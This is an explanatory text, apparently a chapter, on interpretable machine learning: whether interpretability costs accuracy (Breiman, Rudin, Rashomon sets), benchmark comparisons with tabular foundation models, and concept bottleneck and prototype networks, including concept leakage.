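An additive model's curve for a feature shows exactly how the model uses that feature, but it may be a poor guide to how the feature affects the outcome. When features are correlated, it is safer to examine them together or to keep only the one that readers will understand best.

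### Features that people understand

Even a short scorecard is unreadable if its features mean nothing to the reader. In the FICO data, the share of revolving credit in use is named "NetFractionRevolvingBurden", which few borrowers would recognise. The algorithms described so far count features but don't take into account whether a reader would understand them.

*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) tests choosing features for understandability as well as accuracy. The researchers used one data set on telephone customers who might change provider and another on medical measurements that indicate whether someone smokes. About 30 people rated each feature using the Feature Understandability Scale. An algorithm ranked the features by how much they helped prediction and kept the top nine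 for the telephone data and eight for the medical data. From these it chose the five that people understood best. For comparison, the researchers took the five features most useful for prediction, regardless of the ratings.

In the medical data, the second method chose gamma-GTP (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine, height, gender and haemoglobin. The first method chose age and weight instead of gamma-GTP and creatinine. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for smokers and non-smokers, was almost the same, at 75.5% with the understandable features and 75.4% with the others. The result for the telephone data was similar. A model with all 24 medical features averaged 83%, so limiting the model to five features may have reduced accuracy more, although the researchers trained the larger model with different settings.

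The researchers then tested short written explanations based on each set of features. When 59 people rated the explanations separately, the ratings did not differ significantly. Another 60 people saw two explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data.

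This study used a random forest, which combines many trees and is too complicated to read, and explained it with a post-hoc method called SHAP. The selection method would work just as well before fitting a scorecard or an additive model, but the study doesn't show whether people would understand those models better as a result. It recorded which explanation people felt they understood, but didn't test whether they had understood it correctly.

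## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who had co-developed CART decision trees and invented the random forest, argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict. His paper described two "cultures" of modelling. Statisticians assume a formula for how the data arose and estimate its weights, while machine learning researchers treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a model by its predictions. Breiman sided with machine learning but saw a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests predicted better, but he saw no way for a doctor to interpret fifty combined trees.

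Rudin disagrees. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy compared with black boxes. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) claims more narrowly that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated black boxes on most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. Outcomes are noisy when two people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that no lender can record in advance, such as an illness next year, so even the best model makes many mistakes.

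### What Breiman meant by "simple"

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "simple". Rudin thinks Breiman had in mind only linear models and CART trees. She also counts additive models and optimised trees as simple, provided they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

The difference matters because a linear model has to change its score by the same amount for every year of age, while an additive model can use a curve to represent how the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. CART picks its questions greedily, so a good tree of the same size may exist even when CART's tree is poor. Breiman judged all decision trees by CART's performance, although Rudin grants that the computers of 1984 could hardly have searched for better trees.

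Breiman heard a similar objection at the time. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), wrote in a published comment that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. Adjusting for interactions between features didn't help. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

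Hoadley's evidence came from one company, and his colleague's network was tiny by current standards. The list of about 30 features in his model, which he called the "Fat Scorecard", fits on a sheet of paper, but few people could keep it in mind. His result suggests that a long additive model can match a black box, but it provides little evidence about whether a five-line scorecard can.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

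In his 2001 paper, Breiman also observed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. He used it to argue against the statisticians, since two of them could fit different models to the same data, find that both passed the usual checks, and reach different conclusions about how the world works. Rudin now uses the effect against Breiman, arguing that if there are many good models, at least one of them is probably simple.

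To make this precise, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose training loss is close to the lowest possible:

$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of models, $L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, $f^*$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\theta$ is the margin. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole family that belongs to the set:

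$$\text{Rashomon ratio} = \frac{|R(\mathcal{F}, \theta)|}{|\mathcal{F}|}$$

Suppose a family contains a million trees, the best tree misclassifies 20% of the training cases, and $\theta$ is 0.01. If 5,000 trees misclassify 21% or fewer, those trees are the Rashomon set, and the ratio is 0.5%.

The argument for a simple model has three steps:

1. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a whole neighbourhood of models, meaning some model together with every other model within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it.
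2. Simple models can approximate complex ones well. For every model in the complex family, there is a simple model within distance $\varepsilon$.
3. The simple model closest to the centre of the neighbourhood must therefore lie inside it. It belongs to the Rashomon set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model.

If the set contains several neighbourhoods that don't overlap, each has at least one simple model, which gives the developer a choice.

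The second step is an assumption, and most of the argument depends on it. It can be false even when many good models exist. In the earlier example, borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, and the four combinations are equally common. A tree with four leaves predicts every case correctly, and so do countless larger trees that add irrelevant questions. But an additive model without pair terms must get at least one combination wrong, so it misclassifies at least a quarter of the borrowers. The first step can also fail, because a set can contain many scattered models without containing a whole neighbourhood.

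Measuring the Rashomon set directly is often difficult, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard algorithms on the data instead. If the algorithms all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a longer search for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile.

They also used 52 public data sets to study what happens as a family of models grows. They allowed increasingly deep trees for classification, where the outcome is a category, and polynomials of increasingly high degree for regression, where the outcome is a number. In every data set, the best model's training error fell at first and then levelled off, after which the Rashomon ratio shrank. The turning point was often a good choice of complexity, since a larger family added many models but few better ones.

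### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the existence of so many about equally good models to randomness in the outcomes. They cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy. Their argument has four steps.

**Noise makes measured errors less reliable.** Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and then a random 20% of the labels flip. The model is now wrong when it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or when it was right before and the label flipped:

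$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.26$$

If $p$ is the error rate, the variance of the loss on a single case is $p(1-p)$, which the flips raise from 0.09 to about 0.19. With 400 cases, the measured error rate would typically differ from the true one by about 1.5 percentage points before the flips and 2.2 points after.

**Unreliable measurements lead to overfitting.** The algorithm picks the model with the lowest training error, and with more noise, that model is more likely to owe its low error to luck. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $f$ whose true error is close to the best satisfies

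$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, $|R|$ is the number of such models, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the loss among them. Noise increases $\sigma^2$, which allows a larger gap between training and true error. Nobody can calculate this limit in practice because it depends on the whole population, but it shows which quantities matter.

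A careful developer tests the model on data held back from training, sees that it is less accurate there than on the training data, and switches to a simpler family of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real data sets and choosing the depth of CART trees by cross-validation. The more noise they added, the shallower the best trees were.

**Good models make up a larger share of the simpler family.** The researchers found this in 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. A developer who searches among shallow trees therefore has a better chance of finding a good tree that is even simpler.

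In the fourth step, "good" means close to the best model in the same family, so a high Rashomon ratio among shallow trees doesn't show that they are as accurate as deep ones. That conclusion comes from the third step, in which shallow trees did better on the held-back data. But the third step compares only single trees. Random forests and boosted trees have their own ways of limiting overfitting, such as averaging many trees or learning in small steps. Noise weakens the case for a deep tree, but a shallow tree may still be less accurate than a random forest.

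The argument is weak when the labels contain almost no noise. Rudin points out that if a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair. A more complex model can keep improving on such data without fitting random errors, so developers have no reason to switch to a simpler family of models, and there may be few equally good models to choose from. The approximation assumption is also less plausible, since no short formula made of individual pixels recognises chairs nearly as well as a neural network. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks for this reason.

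How close an interpretable model comes to the best accuracy depends here on how uncertain the outcome is, not on the type of data. Even someone who has a woman's mammogram can't be certain whether she will develop breast cancer within five years. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* (Donnelly, 2026) describes an interpretable model that predicts this by measuring local differences between the two breasts and comes close to the best results.

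Rudin goes further and writes that complex neural networks have made no headway on many noisy problems because they can't. Benchmarks can test this prediction.

### How interpretable methods compare with one another

The comparison by Billa and colleagues of 16 interpretable methods covered 137 data sets for regression and 79 for classification with yes-or-no outcomes.

In regression, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the additive model built from thousands of small steps, had the best average rank. The next best were symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, an additive neural network called IGANN, and a regression that includes squares and products of features. Plain linear models were near the bottom. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant when actual scores were compared instead of ranks. A short formula can therefore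 compete with the EBM's set of curves, although symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger data sets, where its formulas stayed very short.

The methods had no stable ranking on classification. The EBM was slightly ahead, and naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank, as one would expect if many different models are about equally good. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would win from properties of the data such as its size and noise. This worked fairly well for regression but failed for classification, so a developer with a yes-or-no outcome has to try several methods.

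The results for trees complicate Rudin's explanation of where Breiman went wrong. GOSDT, which searches for optimal trees, took about a hundred times as long to train as the ordinary greedy method. On these data, its trees were much smaller, and so easier to read, but their accuracy was about the same, if anything slightly lower. The time limit of 300 seconds for each final model, on a single processor core, may have held GOSDT back.

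Billa and colleagues also tested the methods under distribution shift. For classification, they made the outcome up to twice as common, or half as common, in the test data as in the full data set. For regression, they removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter, for example by training on cheap and mid-priced houses and testing on expensive ones. In regression, the EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while decision trees and the regression with multiplied features fell in the rankings. Trees are at a disadvantage in this test because they predict averages of training outcomes, so they cannot predict a price above the highest in the training data. Linear models with a penalty on their weights held up relatively well.

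Both tests changed how common the different outcomes were. They did not cover changes in the features, such as those caused by a hospital buying a new scanner. Rankings also show only which method performed best after the change, so every method could have become much worse.

Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results don't measure how much accuracy a developer loses by avoiding black-box models.

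### The gap to black boxes

Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Results from late 2026 are more mixed, largely because black-box models have improved.

Until recently, the strongest black boxes for tables were boosted trees, such as CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. They add up many small trees, as the EBM does, but each tree can use several features at once, so nobody can redraw the result as one curve per feature. The newer rivals are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables. Such a network takes the labelled training cases and the new case as input and outputs a prediction directly. It doesn't fit a formula to the lender's or hospital's data, so there is none to inspect.

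In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) tested all these types of model on four collections of classification data sets. The table gives the average accuracy of four of the models. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model.

| Collection (data sets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
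| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Breiman was right about linear models, which trail the EBM by four to eight percentage points. Rudin's view holds up fairly well for additive models compared with boosted trees. The EBM and CatBoost are nearly tied on two collections, and CatBoost leads by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. But the foundation model beats the EBM by 1.4 to 5.1 points on every collection. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, a gap of 1.5 points means 150 more wrong predictions.

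The EBM did worse in regression. On 119 data sets, Eisenberg and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the spread of the outcomes, so always guessing the average would score about 1. The EBM scored 0.601, CatBoost 0.537 and the foundation model TabICLv2 0.479. The EBM's errors were therefore about 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

These tests used at most 1,600 training cases from each data set, and flexible models usually have more to gain from extra data. TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 data sets, includes larger ones. It rates methods as chess federations rate players, with an Elo score. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about ten data sets out of eleven, and an untuned random forest has a score of 1,000. Here is a selection from the leaderboard that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) print in *TabAbax*:

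| Method | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,389 | 16.9% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | Many averaged trees | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | Linear model | 949 | 34.6% |

The last column, which TabArena calls improvability, shows the gap between a method's error and the best method's error on each data set (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). If the best method had an AUC of 0.90, a method with a gap of about 20% would have an AUC of about 0.88.

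By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 73% of data sets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on nearly all of them. The EBM rates above the random forest, Breiman's own black-box model, although their margins of error overlap slightly. The trade-off he described between accuracy and interpretability has therefore weakened for the models he knew but returned with newer ones. The leaderboard also changes quickly. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a newer foundation model, LimiX-2-1016, already ranks slightly ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

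The success of foundation models counts against Rudin's prediction that complex neural networks can't make progress on noisy tables. One likely reason for their success is that a network trained on artificial tables learns which patterns are plausible, which protects it from overfitting without making it simple. Cheng and colleagues found that better artificial tables alone raised their own model's regression score by 228 points. But neither they nor Eisenberg and colleagues separate noisy data sets from nearly noise-free ones. The foundation models' lead could come mainly from problems with little noise, where complex models can outperform simple ones under Rudin's theory.

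The comparisons may also understate how much accuracy is lost when a model is simple enough to take in at a glance. An EBM can have a curve for every feature and several pair terms, which is far more to read than a five-line scorecard. The smoking study described earlier provides some evidence of this loss, because its models with five features were less accurate than the one with all 24. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* objects that benchmarks use fixed data, whereas people who can read a model may find errors in the data and correct them.

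A bank or hospital can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model if it runs a foundation model on its own records and compares the result with its best scorecard or additive model. Averages across dozens of data sets don't show the loss for a particular institution. The test takes little computing time. In the regression results of *Xiaomi-TabLDM*, that foundation model needed about 7 seconds of training time per thousand cases, compared with nearly an hour for a tuned combination of CatBoost models. If the foundation model is no more accurate, the institution can use the interpretable one without losing accuracy.

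### Predictions as weighted averages of past cases

Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making part of its prediction readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, present a method called KernelICL. They took a foundation model called TabICL and replaced its last stage, which turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction, with a weighted average of the training labels:

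$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(h(x), h(x_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(h(x), h(x_j))}$$

Here $x$ is the new case, $x_i$ is a training case and $y_i$ is its label, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The network $h$ turns each case into a list of 512 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. The function $K$ gives more weight to cases that lie close together on this map. In one version,

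$$K(h(x), h(x_i)) = e^{-\gamma \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert^2}$$

and a larger $\gamma$ concentrates the weight on the nearest cases.

Suppose three past borrowers receive weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted. The new borrower's predicted risk of default is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%. A loan officer could look up all three files.

Making the last stage explicit reduced accuracy very little. On 55 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the best version of KernelICL averaged 82.9% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of a single TabICL model. TabICL reached 83.3% in its normal form, which averages the predictions of many slightly different runs. CatBoost reached 81.5%.

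The average usually includes far more than three cases, however. Miftachov and colleagues measure how widely the weights are spread with a quantity called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log w_i\Big)$$

If five cases share the weight equally, the perplexity is 5. For the version that uses the formula for $K$ above, the average perplexity was about 29% of the number of training cases. With 10,000 training cases, that would be equivalent to using 2,900 equally weighted cases for each prediction. A version that gives equal weight to the nearest neighbours and ignores all other cases used about 12%, or some 1,200 cases. The version that nearly matches TabICL uses too many cases for a loan officer to check by hand. With only five neighbours, which a person could check, accuracy fell to 81.3%, about the same as CatBoost's.

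The larger problem is that a person can verify that the weights produce the prediction, but not why the map $h$ places two borrowers close together, because $h$ is a large neural network. The network also receives the labels of the training cases before it computes any positions, so it could put all the borrowers it classifies as risky in one region and all the safe ones in another. The new borrower would then have neighbours who defaulted because the network had already classified her as risky, and averaging their labels would only repeat that classification. The explanation would describe the last step accurately but leave out how the network classified her, which determined the prediction.

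Miftachov and colleagues used a diabetes data set to look for signs that the map makes sense. Compared with ordinary nearest neighbours, KernelICL chose patients who were much more alike in blood glucose and body mass index, two established risk factors, and less alike in skin thickness. With five neighbours, it was correct for 75.3% of test patients, against 68.8% for the ordinary method. These results are encouraging, but they come from checking an opaque component after training, much like a post-hoc explanation. They describe average behaviour on one data set and can't show why a particular patient was matched with five others.

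KernelICL is best described as interpretable only in its final step. This may be enough for a doctor, who can compare the five patients with her own and ignore the prediction if they seem irrelevant. It helps a rejected borrower less, because she can learn which past borrowers the model compared her with but not what she would have to change to be compared with different ones.

Eisenberg and colleagues try to fill this gap with TICL³, which gives each case its own linear formula. It first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole data set. For each new case, it then finds up to 400 training cases that the foundation model treats as similar and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models, so every feature has a visible weight. Across the four collections, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage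 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

The foundation model still determines which cases count as similar, and Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't describe this step. A small change in an applicant's record can bring in different neighbours and abruptly change her formula. A weight of zero can also mislead, because even if the formula gives no weight to her age, age may have determined which past borrowers the model compared her with, and therefore the formula itself.

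## Can models of images and language be built so that people understand them?

Scorecards, trees and additive models rely on columns that each mean something on their own, but the meaning of a pixel or word depends on what surrounds it. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) note in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas images and sentences have an order. If a bird moves ten pixels to the left, a rule about pixel 4,017 may now apply to the sky instead of the bird's wing. Counting a few words works somewhat better, since a word like "refund" in a customer's email is informative. But "the food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" contain exactly the same words. A short formula over pixels or words is therefore easy to read but rarely accurate. Image and language tasks also tend to have little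 noise, which weakens the argument that at least one of the accurate models is probably simple.

Developers usually use a neural network to process the raw pixels or words and make a later stage readable. How much a person can understand depends on how much of the model's computation happens in that readable stage.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". It then predicts the label from those concepts alone:

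$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ is the list of concept scores and $\hat{y}$ is the final prediction. The function $g$ is a large neural network, and $f$ is much smaller, often a weighted sum.

Early versions of this idea were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for two tasks. One was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The other was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

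Suppose that a simplified model for knees uses only two concepts, each graded from 0 to 3:

$$\text{severity} = 0.4 + 0.5 \times \text{joint narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{bone spurs}$$

The network $g$ gives an X-ray a 1 for joint narrowing and a 2 for bone spurs, so the predicted severity is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.7. A radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to a 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.9. She can do this without retraining the model or knowing how $g$ works, and the change shows her how much bone spurs affect the prediction.

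Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in several ways. With independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts in the training data. With joint training, both stages learn together by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the true value of concept $j$ in image $i$. The first term measures errors in the final prediction, the second measures errors in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. These were the errors in 2020:

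| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. Joint training recovered most of the loss by adjusting the concept scores from $g$ to improve the final prediction.

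The researchers then simulated an expert who replaces predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with a very low $\lambda$, corrections made its predictions slightly worse, because its concept scores no longer matched their names well enough for a correct value to help.

### Scores that contain more than their names

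Researchers call this problem leakage. A concept score carries information that its name doesn't convey. Suppose wrens and sparrows both have brown wings, and $g$ gives "brown wings" a score of 0.91 for wrens and 0.97 for sparrows. A person would read both scores as "yes", but $f$ can tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.94.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this. During training, it may learn to use the tumour grade score to store whatever it can infer about the cancer's spread. If a doctor then corrects the grade, she also overwrites this hidden information, and the recommendation may change for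 a reason unrelated to the grade.

They measure leakage for concept $i$ as

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\big(0,\; U(\hat{c}_i) - U(c_i)\big), \qquad U(c) = I(c; y) / H(y)$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted score and $c_i$ the true value. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, $I(c; y)$ is the amount by which knowing $c$ reduces it, and $U(c)$ is therefore the share of the uncertainty that $c$ removes. If a bird's true wing colour removes 20% of the uncertainty about its species and the predicted score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15.

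Accuracy alone doesn't reveal leakage. On one artificial data set, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that each got about 99% of the concepts and 99% of the labels right. When given the true concepts, one model did as well as a final stage trained on them from the start, while the other's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower.

Leakage increased when training gave the concepts little weight, when the list of concepts lacked something that the label depended on, and when the scores for a yes-or-no concept could take any value. Developers often choose a weighted sum for $f$ because it is easy to follow, but this can make the concepts themselves less trustworthy. A weighted sum can't express combinations of concepts, so if the label depends on them, training tends to push them into the concept scores. In seven of nine comparisons, leakage was higher when a weighted sum was too simple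 for the task.

### What the bird models recognised

The bird photographs became the standard test for concept bottleneck models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the models' accuracy the concepts could explain. They trained classifiers using only the attributes that annotators had marked for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is over 70%. The concepts could support higher accuracy than 37.5%, since only one person annotated each photograph and a network can detect gradations that yes-or-no labels miss, but these two factors would have to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

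The training labels explain part of it. Koh and colleagues had cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings", even if the wings are hidden. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with what annotators recorded for each photograph only about 82% of the time. The 2020 models matched the labels about 97% of the time, and to do that a model has to recognise the species from other clues and fill in its typical attributes. The model therefore appears to use the black wings to identify the species, when it has already recognised the species and inferred the wing colour from that.

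When the researchers restricted a network so that each concept score depended on one small patch of the photograph, the accuracy of predictions made from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. The unrestricted network had evidently been using clues from the whole picture. Even the restricted network often used the bird's head as evidence for concepts about its body, wings and tail. In a popular variant called a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the concept score.

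The problem also occurs beyond birds. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of concept model on three image collections, two of which include objects other than birds. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, often marked pixels outside the region showing the concept, even in models with high concept accuracy.

These results also affect the value of corrections. If the "curved beak" score reflects the whole bird, $f$ has learned to treat it as general evidence about the species. A birdwatcher who changes the score after looking at the beak gives $f$ a number with a different meaning.

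### Attempts to stop leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before $f$ uses it, which would remove the difference between the wren and the sparrow. Alshami and colleagues confirm that rounded concepts leak less, but models that use them are often less accurate and harder to train. Rounding also doesn't solve the problem of the bird labels, because each species has its own pattern of typical attributes. A network that recognises the species can still pass on the species as a pattern of zeros and ones.

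*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty during training. For each concept, a small extra function predicts the network's internal number from the concept's true value, and the penalty grows with the error. All brown-winged birds must then have roughly the same number for "brown wings", which leaves little room for information about the species.

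To test the penalty, they withheld some attributes from the list of concepts and measured how much the internal numbers revealed about those attributes. The table compares an ordinary concept model with the strictest version of the new model. "Leaked" is the share of uncertainty about the withheld attributes that the internal numbers removed, beyond what the listed concepts explain.

| Images | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
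|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the artificial images, the penalty removed all the leakage, and accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts contain little information about the right answer. The ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy had come from information that a user couldn't see. On photographs, accuracy fell by two to four percentage points, but much of the leakage remained, especially on CIFAR-10.

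Other researchers avoid labelling concepts by hand. They ask a language model to list relevant concepts, and a second model trained on images and captions scores each picture against the list. However, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if an image network already separates the classes well, a long enough list of random concepts will preserve that separation. A model with hundreds of sensible concept names may therefore be accurate for reasons unrelated to the names. The paper proposes dividing the task into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Random concepts could then match the model's accuracy only if every decision had a large set of them.

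*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about their images, so if the model still predicts well, it must be using other information. The paper's own model, which represents how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage. A model with automatically written concepts leaked strongly.

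Even a leakage score near zero can mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Its score was low because it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most real lists of concepts are incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga trained two models on the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. The other, which could also use 500 unnamed numbers, identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

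Models with such a side channel often ignore corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by penalizing wrong predictions made when all the named concepts have their true values. The model then learned to use the concepts when someone supplied them, and corrections improved its accuracy. It also weighted the concepts much like the model without leakage. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five highest-weighted concepts, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting points.

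This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that people can understand the model. The gain of 26 percentage points came from the unnamed numbers, and a user who knows the largest weights still can't tell what the other numbers contributed to a particular prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without leakage can't explain more. But the model without leakage bases its whole prediction on the concepts it displays, even if it is often wrong.

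The choice depends on the user. A birdwatcher who wants the right species and can correct obvious mistakes may prefer the more accurate model. A doctor who must justify a treatment needs to know whether the displayed reasons are the ones the model actually used. Parisini and colleagues suggest first training flexible classifiers on the true concepts alone. If even these perform poorly and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

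### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, without needing anyone to label concepts. For example, it might identify a wren because the tail looks like the tail of a particular wren in the training data.

ProtoPNet, the best-known design, works as follows:

1. A neural network divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
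2. The network compares every patch with each of its prototypes, which are lists of numbers taken from patches of training images. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the closest patch.
3. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

The score for class $k$ is

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj} \, \max_p \, s(z_p, q_j)$$

where $z_p$ describes patch $p$ of the new image, $q_j$ is prototype $j$, $s$ measures their similarity, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that prototype for the class. If a bird's tail has a similarity of 3 to a wren-tail prototype with a weight of 1.5, the match adds 4.5 to the score for "wren". A user can see both patches and check the sum.

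But the neural network computes the similarity, and two patches that it scores as similar may look unrelated to a person. Even when they look alike, the picture doesn't show whether the network matched them on colour, shape or background. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses prototype networks as an example of models in which only part of the design is readable. KernelICL, the method that averages the outcomes of similar past borrowers, has the same weakness.

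User studies of prototypes have had mixed results. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people looked at prototypes for ten classes of everyday images. They guessed the class correctly 98% of the time from ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time from those of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Yet they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's individual prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. A few clear prototypes can make the class obvious even if most of the set is unhelpful.

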